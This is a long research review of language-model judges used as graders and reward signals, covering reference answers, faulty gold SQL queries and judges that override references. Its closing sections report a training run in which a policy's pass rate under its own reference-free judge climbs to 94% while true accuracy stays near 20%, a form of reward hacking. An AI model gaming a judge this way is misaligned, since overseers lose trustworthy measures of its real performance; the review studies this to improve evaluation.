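For short answers, a cheap judge seems to be enough. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that searches the web to answer questions. Many earlier search agents learned from a reward based on how many words an answer shared with the gold answer. That reward gives 0.67 to "June 3, 1943" when the right date is 2 June 1943, and 0 to "56,000" when the gold answer is "56000".

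The team replaced it with a reference-based judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the agent learned to answer far more questions correctly. To check the judge, they compared its verdicts with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs five times as much. The two agreed on 1,148 of 1,176 cases (97.6%). The researchers checked the other 28 by hand and found that the cheaper model was wrong in 15 and the more expensive one in 13. Training with another inexpensive judge, GPT-5 Nano, worked about as well.

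Two judges can agree and both be wrong, but the team also inspected 100 of the more expensive model's verdicts and found few problems. A bigger limitation is that the questions were concrete and had short answers. The researchers had also used a stronger model to remove ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers from the test set. Good gold answers were scarce. When the researchers later cleaned their training data in the same way, they discarded 62% of the original questions.

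### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how judges grade without a reference answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One asks how a two-year lease on some telephones affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, and had six language models answer all 200. Three people graded each of the 1,200 responses, marking it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

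Five of the six models also served as judges. They graded with no reference, with an answer they had written themselves, or with the expert's answer. The human grades also showed whether each judge had answered the question correctly when it took the test.

The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases where the judge and the experts agree, and p_e is the share expected if each kept its own acceptance rate but gave its verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every case. If 80% of responses are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the experts 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

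This table shows kappa when the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair:

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer | Could answer: expert's answer | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own answer | Couldn't answer: expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
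| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, most of the judges agreed well with the experts on questions they could answer and poorly on the rest. Showing them the expert's answer removed most of that difference. Showing a judge its own answer improved agreement when the judge could answer the question, but otherwise usually reduced it, because the judge was then comparing the responses to a wrong answer.

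Grading responses one at a time is closer to what a judge does when it assigns rewards, and it was harder. Without a reference, agreement was only moderate even on questions the judge could answer, with kappa between 0.23 and 0.61. On questions it couldn't answer, kappa was between 0.03 and 0.18, and showing it the expert's answer raised this to between 0.56 and 0.81.

A weak judge with good references can therefore beat a stronger one without them. Grading one response at a time with the experts' answers, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't. GPT-4o, using its own answers, reached 0.52 and 0.13. The two models could answer different questions, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but Krumdick and colleagues report the same ordering when both models grade the same responses.

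The judges also accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, and the difference was especially large when they had no reference or one they had written themselves. This bias matters when a model judges its own answers during training.

### Does grading depend on solving?

Adding a correct answer to the prompt fixed most of the grading problem on the same questions, which suggests that judges grade poorly because they can't solve the question. The split between answerable and unanswerable questions is weaker evidence, because some questions may be hard to answer and also hard to grade for some other reason, such as long responses.

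*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models that solved more problems were also better at choosing the better of two responses. When the prompt included the correct answer, judging accuracy rose to around 95% for all the models, and most of the differences between them disappeared.

The models still misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve. In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2 and the answer is 8 + 2 = 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly on its own, but as a judge it preferred a response that found the point (2, 2) and answered 4, and it criticised the response that answered 10.

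Qwen could answer the question but didn't use that ability when given two finished responses. This fits poorly with the hypothesis in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that a judge must in effect answer the question before grading, and better with Zhou's view that the judge scores how plausible a response looks. The obvious remedy is commit-first judging, in which the judge has to write its own answer before it uses the one it is scoring.

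In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for caution about the link between a judge's ability to answer a question and its ability to grade answers to it. They tested 11 judges on 21 tasks and scored them with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. On MMLU-Pro, the judges scored between 86% and 91% on questions they could answer, and between 33% and 55% on those they couldn't.

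Much of that difference may come from the answers being graded. Other models tend to be able to answer the same questions that one model can, so most responses to those questions are correct. A judge that accepts every response has an F1 of 95% when 90% of the responses are correct, but 33% when 20% are. This gap is as large as the real ones, even though the judge cannot tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

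Lin and colleagues addressed this by calculating the correlation between solving a question and grading it correctly, controlling for whether the graded answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise test is less exposed to this problem because every pair contained one correct and one wrong response. The gap they found was still large. So the link between solving and grading seems real, but it is weaker than a simple comparison of averages suggests.

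Other results point in both directions:

- *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares pairs of responses, one written with the help of a user's feedback and one without. A judge preferred the version with feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where it could have improved the response unaided, and 72.2% of the time on queries where it needed the feedback.
- In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), models' scores on general benchmarks didn't consistently predict how well they judged the safety of responses. Safety judgements often turn on context and policy, so being good at answering questions may simply matter less there.

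A more optimistic view is that checking an answer takes less ability than producing it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the recurring finding in a large literature. It is clearly true of some tasks, such as sudoku, where anyone can check a completed puzzle even if they couldn't have solved it. If most tasks were like this, a judge could grade work well beyond its own ability and wouldn't need a reference.

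But the advantage of checking depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts and found that checking them was reliably easier than recalling them only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. In the shop example, nothing about the number 20 shows that it is wrong. To reject it, a judge has to work out what the question means and what the query computes, which is most of the work of writing the correct query.

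### Are judges too generous?

Many judges tend to accept too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers that Lin and colleagues' judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied this in three languages. They first tested how much the judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to give credit to wrong answers. In the setting where it had the largest effect, adding a reference reversed 85% of the judge's verdicts. The evidence that such changes were improvements comes from the subset of answers that people had also graded, where the changes generally brought the judge closer to the human verdict.

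Most of the judges discussed so far are models from 2024 or early 2025, and stronger ones might need less help. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models as judges. The test used 755 questions about a type of solar cell, such as what the median efficiency is for devices made in a certain way. A program computed every gold answer from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B answered the questions, and only 20.4% of their 4,530 answers were correct.

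The table shows how each judge graded with and without the gold answer. The difference between a judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers is the gap in average reward between them. This gap was 31 points for the small judge that Zhou tested.

| Judge | Gold answer shown? | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 97.7% | 0.1% | 97.6 | 0.98 |
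| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 69.3% | 11.1% | 58.2 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 83.4% | 10.3% | 73.1 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 58.9% | 45.7% | 13.2 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 92.7% | 17.0% | 75.7 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77.6% | 58.0% | 19.6 | 0.11 |

Both small models had a higher kappa with the gold answer than Opus had without it, which matches what Krumdick and colleagues found with much older models. Without the gold answer, the small judges barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Opus did much better and wasn't especially lenient overall. It rejected 30.7% of correct answers but also accepted some wrong ones. These errors roughly cancelled out, so its estimate of the systems' accuracy, 23.0%, was close to the truth and would, on its own, have made the judge look reliable.

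These questions are an extreme case. A judge can't work out the median of hundreds of measurements by thinking harder. Giving Opus up to eight passages from the scientific literature hardly helped (a kappa of 0.58). But text-to-SQL questions are similar, because the answer depends on rows that the judge may never see.

Opus accepted wrong answers most often from the one system, out of six, that could query the database with SQL. Without the gold answer, it accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. With the gold answer, it accepted 0.8%. Some of the wrong answers came from queries that took a mean where the question asked for a median. Such a query returns a precise figure from a real database, and nothing in the answer shows that it answers a different question. Showing Opus the query and its results without the gold answer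 helped, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers.

### References from a stronger model

If experts are too expensive, a stronger model could write the reference answers for a weaker judge. The stronger model only has to answer each question once, while the judge may have to grade many outputs per question.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reference answers help judges on open-ended instructions, which often have no single right answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and 11 weaker models judged pairs of responses from five datasets. Accuracy here means the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the same response as the human annotators, whose preferences can depend on style and length as well as correctness.

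| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference, basic prompt | 72.3% |
| No reference, the researchers' improved prompt | 73.7% |
| A reference the judge wrote itself | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's reference, inserted into the same prompt | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's reference, with instructions on how to use it | 79.1% |

Replacing the judge's own answer with GPT-4o's gained less than one percentage point. Another prompt from earlier work that inserted a reference reached 74.8%. Most of the improvement came only when the prompt included instructions for using the reference. These were to check facts and numbers against it, consider how closely each response matched its quality, and mark down material that went beyond it.

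Shi and colleagues conclude that the older prompts gave too little guidance. This makes sense for open-ended tasks. It is obvious how to use a reference like "30", but a reference summary or piece of advice is one good reply among many, and a response can differ from it without being worse. Unless the prompt says which differences matter, the judge may go back to comparing the two responses without the reference.

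The guided prompt helped weak judges the most. Mistral-Nemo improved from 63.7% to 73.2%, while Llama-3.1-70B, already one of the best judges, only went from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B got slightly worse. The references also made the judges agree more often, with two judges agreeing on 81.4% of pairs on average, up from 76.6%.

The researchers then used these judges to train two policies, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference for each of 60,000 instructions, for about $40 in total, and each policy first learned to imitate these references. The policy then wrote five responses to each instruction and compared all ten possible pairs itself. The best and worst responses became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred outputs more likely without a separate reward model.

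| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, scored by word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO, judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judge with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Showing the judge the reference added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard across the two policies. The policies had already trained on these same references, so showing them to the judge helped beyond that training. Both policies improved substantially in coding and mathematics, as one would expect if references mainly help a judge check correctness. Qwen gained less on creative tasks.

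However, language models also score both benchmarks, by comparing the policy's responses with GPT-4's. The experiment therefore shows that training with references produced responses that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored higher, but it doesn't directly show that more of the responses were correct. Qwen's 2.3-point gain on Arena-Hard is also about the size of the margin of error on each score.

Another result makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. When the references came from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3, showing them to Llama added only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard. DeepSeek-V3's better references had added far less on Arena-Hard. GPT-4o judges Arena-Hard, and it may have favoured responses that resembled the writing of GPT-4o-mini, a closely related model.

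When questions do have right answers, the correctness of the reference matters most. Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges GPT-4o's answers as references, using only the questions it had answered correctly according to human graders. The average kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.46 with no reference. The difference between 0.61 and 0.69 is within the margin of error, so people may only need to check a model's answers instead of writing their own.

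Using unchecked reference answers is risky. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 maths and reasoning references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. When judges were given deliberately wrong references, their kappa fell to 0.21, well below their kappa with no reference.

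## When does a reference mislead, and what should the judge see instead?

Experts write wrong references too, and text-to-SQL datasets contain many of them. Correct references can also mislead. A wrong query may happen to return the gold result, a judge may disregard the reference, or a good output may differ from it because the task has many good outputs.

### Wrong gold queries

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* describes ReViSQL, a method for training text-to-SQL models, and the audit behind its training data. The researchers randomly sampled about 2,500 items from BIRD's training set. An AI reviewer built on OpenAI's o3 examined each item first and could run up to 30 queries on the database. A human expert then worked through the item with a checklist before reading the AI's report, and a second expert checked the result.

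They found that 52.1% of the gold queries were wrong, along with 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the accompanying hints. One question is about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its gold query filters for more than 10. Other errors are easier to miss, such as a gold query that returns only one movie when the question is about the movies with the most ratings, even if several are tied.

When the gold query is wrong, a policy that answers correctly usually gets no reward, while one that repeats the annotator's mistake gets full reward. Correcting the gold queries mattered for training because an automatic check required each corrected query to return a different result from the original.

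When the AI reviewer reported an error, the experts agreed 90.6% of the time, but the reviewer caught only 24.5% of the errors they found. The experts also made mistakes. The second expert rejected 16.2% of the first-round corrections, and some items took four rounds.

A similar AI reviewer scored much higher in an earlier audit by an overlapping team. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the 498 test questions in BIRD Mini-Dev. Their reviewer caught 85.7% of the 161 errors that the company Arcwise had already listed there. Arcwise's list may have contained mostly the more obvious errors, which would explain the difference.

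These audits are strict, and Jin and colleagues count ambiguous questions as errors. But Arcwise's separate review found errors in 32.3% of the same questions.

Faulty gold queries also distort comparisons between systems. Jin and colleagues corrected 100 questions from BIRD's development set and retested 16 systems on them. One system's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to first. Pourreza and colleagues compared the rewards in Reasoning-SQL on the same development set. With this many faulty gold queries, the small differences they found are weak evidence of which reward is better.

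### Training on corrected data

The ReViSQL researchers trained a large open-weight model, Kimi-K2.6, on the original BIRD training set and on their corrected sample, which is about a quarter of the size. They tested it on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. One corrects only the gold queries, and the other also corrects the questions and hints. (The approximate figures follow from the differences that the researchers report.)

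| Training | Test with corrected gold queries | Test with everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 81% | about 85% |
| Original data, adjusted reward | about 74% | about 80% |
| Corrected data, execution match as the reward | 88.6% | about 90% |
| Corrected data, adjusted reward | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| The same, with a vote among 16 queries | 93.0% | 94.2% |

Training on the original data made the model worse, apparently because it learned the annotators' mistakes. A model trained on uncorrected data correctly removed duplicates with `DISTINCT` in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

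The trained model's accuracy is 93.0%, about the same as the 92.96% BIRD reports for humans. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a different set of BIRD questions and the model's margin of error runs from 90.4% to 94.9%.

Much the same team helped correct the test questions, so the model may simply have learned the correctors' conventions. But the researchers also trained a second model, Qwen3-235B, and tested it on two versions of Spider 2, a harder benchmark. Training on the corrected data beat training on the original data by 12 and 14 percentage points. These tests also have flaws. Jin and colleagues found errors in 62.8% of the 121 items they could check in one of the two versions.

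Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly 100% wrong answers used in an earlier experiment on mathematics problems and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were merely written differently from the reference. The model trained on these answers had come within 5% of one trained on correct answers, and some earlier research had suggested from such results that reinforcement learning tolerates wrong answer keys surprisingly well.

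Training only on the wrong answers gave accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang also tried several training algorithms that might cope better with errors, but when half the answers were wrong, none did noticeably better than plain GRPO. In text-to-SQL, they corrected 600 BIRD items and trained five models on each version. The models scored 5 to 12 points lower when trained on the uncorrected version.

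The harm from a wrong gold answer depends partly on whether the policy ever produces that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) classifies wrong labels on this basis. If none of the policy's samples match the wrong answer, they all get zero reward and the group has no effect on training. If some do match, training reinforces the mistake. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, the wrong answers came from the same model they then trained, so the model could easily produce them.

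Using random numbers as gold answers did even more damage, leaving the model worse than before training. This may be because the policy rarely matches a random number, so most of what it learns comes from chance matches. In a group of 16 samples, a single match gets an advantage of about +3.9.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theory of training with an unreliable checker. It predicts that wrong solutions to a question die out during training if the checker makes few enough mistakes, and otherwise multiply until they dominate, with a sharp boundary between the two outcomes. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors reproduced this boundary. Wrong solutions could easily come to dominate when a question has a wrong gold query, because the reward then favours a wrong answer over the right one.

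### Wrong queries that return the right result

Execution match can reward a wrong query even when the gold query is right. Suppose Lee's two orders contain one item each, priced at 20 and 40. The gold query averages the order totals, while the wrong query averages the item prices. The totals equal the prices here, so both queries return 30.

Reasoning-SQL's reward would score the wrong query higher here, at 8.46, than the correct query that divides Lee's spending by the number of orders, at 8.42. The wrong query passes execution match, so it gets full judge marks without being sent to the judge.

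This example follows a real one in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a post about ReViSQL by Thinking Machines, whose training service the researchers used. There, the policy averaged item prices for a customer who bought books, and got the reward because each of his orders contained a single item.

To find out how common this is, the ReViSQL researchers used VeriEQL, a program that looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. For Lee, one order with two items at 10 and 20 would be enough, since the gold query returns 30 and the wrong query returns 15. In a pilot training run of 300 steps, an average of 32.8% of positive rewards went to queries that VeriEQL showed were not equivalent to the gold query, and the share didn't fall as the policy improved.

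The true figure could be higher, because the researchers limited VeriEQL to two rows per table. For example, two numbers always have the same mean and median, so VeriEQL couldn't distinguish a query that takes the mean of a column from one that takes the median. It also can't handle some SQL functions, and the researchers left the reward unchanged in those cases.

But strict equivalence can be too demanding. If the shop allows only one item per order, averaging item prices always gives the right answer.

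The researchers reduced the reward from 1 to 0.8 when VeriEQL found a difference. They didn't reduce it to zero because VeriEQL itself can fail. How much this helps depends on the rest of the group. With rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, GRPO magnifies the small difference, so the penalty would be as effective as a complete rejection. But if the rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, the wrong query still gets an advantage of about +0.77, compared with +1.21 for the correct one. (ReViSQL used a related algorithm called CISPO.)

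The adjusted reward also penalised the policy for not working through the hints that came with a question. In an earlier check, 8 of 33 failures had come from ignoring a hint, such as one that defined "sodium-free" as containing no sodium at all. With the new penalties, only 1 of 23 failures did. Together, the two changes to the reward added 2.8 points on one test and 3.8 on the other, but the researchers don't report how much each contributed.

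### When the judge doesn't believe the reference

A reference-based judge is supposed to compare an answer with the reference, even if it would have answered differently itself. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. The judge was supposed to accept any response that agreed with the new reference.

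In one case, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference answer and the response are Bing Russell. The judge, GPT-4o, rejected the response because it judged the correct answer to be Shere Khan.

The table shows how often six of the 13 judges accepted a response that matched the replaced reference. With the original references, all six accepted at least 94% of matching responses.

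| Judge | General questions, random | General questions, plausible | Science questions, random | Science questions, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% | 32.1% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 98.4% | 30.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.6% | 96.0% | 14.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

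GPT-5 hardly had this problem, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did far better than the ordinary one, although Lee, Hwang and colleagues describe the problem as a fundamental limitation of AI judges. Making a judge larger didn't reliably help.

Reasoning models sometimes made the opposite mistake, accepting the true answer even though it didn't match the reference. On science questions with random references, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3 did this 76% of the time, and GPT-5 did it 8% of the time.

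Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only somewhat. On general questions, random references lowered its overall grading accuracy by 37.3 points. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced that loss to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3 points, and on science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 examples in which this reasoning had led to a wrong verdict, and in every one GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the reference.

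Rejecting Bing Russell is a mistake only because the judge's job was to follow the reference. When half of the gold queries in a dataset are wrong, a judge that can reject them could be useful. But it might also reject a correct reference when its own answer is wrong, which is when a reference helps most.

One experiment suggests that this may be uncommon. On questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, it graded almost equally well whether it was given that reference or its own answer as the reference. So judges seem to follow a reference even on questions they would have got wrong themselves, at least when they don't hold the opposing belief strongly. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that experts' answers helped judges most on questions they couldn't answer. The judges also followed replaced references more readily on facts that change quickly,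 which they are probably less sure of.

### When a reference is one good answer among many

Some questions have more than one reasonable reading, and the gold query has to pick one. For example, "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city of Fresno or in the county, and the gold query uses the county. ReViSQL inspected 64 of its final model's remaining failures and attributed 44 to ambiguous questions like this.

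In summarisation, nearly every task has many good outputs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied what happens when a judge sees a reference summary. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find factual errors in 310 news summaries, for which people had already labelled the individual sentences. The researchers varied whether it saw the original article, a correct summary written by a person, both or neither:

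| What the judge saw with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged as errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.544 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.535 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 |

Precision, the share of flagged sentences that contained errors, rose from 0.544 to 0.739 when the judge saw the article. Adding the reference summary lowered it by 0.160, reversing 82% of the gain.

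Suppose an article reports a flood and also mentions that the mayor resigned. The reference summary leaves out the resignation, but the summary under review includes it. A judge that checks the summary against the reference may call the resignation an error, even though the article supports it.

It is less obvious why the reference did harm when the judge could also see the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two short summaries because that was easier than finding the relevant passage in the article. They didn't test this explanation directly.

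Shi and colleagues found that references helped judges on open-ended tasks, but most of the benefit came from a prompt that explained how to use them. Their judges also chose between two responses instead of flagging individual errors. Kumar and colleagues kept the rest of the prompt the same in all four conditions, so clearer instructions might have reduced the damage.

The result comes from one dataset and one judge, although two repeat runs of the conditions with a reference gave nearly the same accuracy. It also relies on a small language model to match the judge's complaints to sentences, and nobody checked those matches by hand.

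On questions with a single right answer, the reference helped. The researchers measured the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it leaves alone. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The judge scored 0.645 with only the question and the answer being judged, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 with the reference answer. Adding the reference to the passage improved the score by 0.051. Part of the reference's advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

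### Why the source is usually better

The source is whatever the output has to respect, such as the article behind a summary or the instructions behind a reply. Kumar and colleagues give a condition for when a judge has seen enough. Let w be the source, h(w) the part or version of it that the judge sees, and a(y, w) the verdict that an output y deserves. What the judge sees is sufficient if

$$h(w) = h(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(y,w) = a(y,w') \quad \text{for every } y$$

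A judge can always be right only if, whenever two situations look the same to it, every output deserves the same verdict in both. Suppose two articles cover the flood, but only one mentions the mayor's resignation. Both could have the same reference summary. A sentence about the resignation is correct for one article and an error for the other, but a judge that sees only the reference summary can't tell which article was summarized. It will be wrong in one of the two cases, however capable it is.

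The reference meets the condition when a question has one right answer. If Lee spends 30 per order on average, a judge needs only that figure to grade any number the policy gives.

A judge can also miss an error when it doesn't see the source of an answer. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, someone wanted to know what it usually costs to build another storey onto a home. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

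A stronger judge didn't make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 claims from 11 datasets, the balanced accuracy of three judges was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, even though the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

Kumar and colleagues base their account on cybernetics, the study of how systems control themselves. The theory was much more useful for suggesting experiments than for predicting their results. They wrote down 83 specific predictions in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met the standard they had set, 50 went in the expected direction, and most of the theory's numerical predictions failed. The two predictions about the reference summary held. They kept the record of these predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check it.

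The judge may not need the whole source. In a test on answers based on retrieved passages, the three sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the text. Given only those sentences, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% given the full text, but raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

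Giving the judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. When the researchers substituted passages from an unrelated question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The right source hardly helped with long documents, raising balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. For translations from English into two other languages, showing the judge the English original made it miss more errors.

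In text-to-SQL, the source would be the question, any hints, the description of the tables and the data. With these, a judge can notice that order 1 contains two items and that the wrong query never adds them up, but it has to work this out for itself. In Han and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 saw the query and its results and still accepted many of one system's wrong answers.

### Feedback from a judge that can't see the task

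A judge that lacks the source can do more damage when another model acts on its complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this with instructions a program can check, such as length limits or required keywords. Two models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 such constraints in total. A judge criticised each response, the model that wrote it made revisions, and the program counted how many constraints the new version met.

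| Feedback | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| From a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| None, just a request to revise | 87% |
| An exact list of the constraints not met | 90% |

The judge that couldn't see the instructions made the responses considerably worse. Revisions based on its feedback fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, while a simple request to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had criticized something that was already right. The other 146 were side effects of changes made elsewhere in the response. On a smaller set of 300 responses, repeating the process lowered the share of constraints met each time, from 85% at the start to 73%, 71% and then 68%.

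Showing the judge the instructions prevented this damage, but its feedback was barely more useful than simply asking for a revision. On arithmetic problems, the same judge's feedback lowered the share of correct solutions from 88% to 86%, even though the judge could see the problem. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved the solutions when it saw the problem, so the benefit depends on the judge as well as on what it sees.

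Most judges see at least the user's request, so hiding the entire task is an extreme test. The researchers also ran a version on the 300 responses in which the judge saw the request but not the constraints. A similar situation arises when a chatbot's developer puts the rules in a separate prompt that the judge never receives. Acting on the judge's feedback still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points.

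## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that has no reference?

Training favours whichever answers earn more reward, so a policy can learn to make mistakes that the judge misses. Zhou measured the size of this effect with Qwen3-4B, the small judge that accepted 65% of wrong answers before any training.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the judge. It answered each grade-school maths question four times with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off, returning only a final answer and a short trace of its working. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 using the question, the answer and the trace, but no reference. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.

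When the model accepted one of its answers to a question and rejected another, the two became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training round used 128 questions.

Zhou measured the policy's accuracy on 1,319 held-out questions by using a program to compare its final answers with gold answers. Neither the policy nor the judge ever saw the gold answers, and the reward did not use them.

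| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's true accuracy | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge's pass rate | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Correct answers accepted | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

(In the right-hand column, the first two figures are averages over three runs and the last two come from one run.)

After training, the judge accepted 94% of the policy's answers, but only 20% were correct. The judge had accepted nearly all the correct answers before training, so almost all of the increase in the pass rate came from wrong ones. The difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers shrank from 31 points to 6. When Zhou continued training for five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still didn't change significantly.

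### The judge-truth gap and its ceiling

The judge-truth gap is the judge's pass rate minus the policy's true accuracy. Let c be the accuracy, f the false-positive rate, and m the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so its pass rate is

$$p = c(1-m) + (1-c)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

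$$p - c = (1-c)f - cm$$

Before training, this is 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507, which matches the pass rate of 0.716 minus the accuracy of 0.209.

The false-positive rate can't be more than 1 and the false-negative rate can't be less than 0, so

$$p - c \le 1 - c$$

The gap reaches this ceiling when the judge accepts everything. Here the ceiling was about 0.8, and training raised the gap from 0.51 to 0.74.

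A small gap doesn't mean the judge is good, because the two kinds of error can cancel out, as they did for Claude Opus 5.5 in Han and colleagues' test.

A low ceiling at the start of training also may not stay low, because the ceiling rises if the policy becomes less accurate. A policy that is right 90% of the time has a ceiling of 0.1, but if training lowered its accuracy to 50%, the ceiling would rise to 0.5. Zhou could predict the ceiling from the starting accuracy because accuracy hardly changed.

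### Is the judge's reward to blame?

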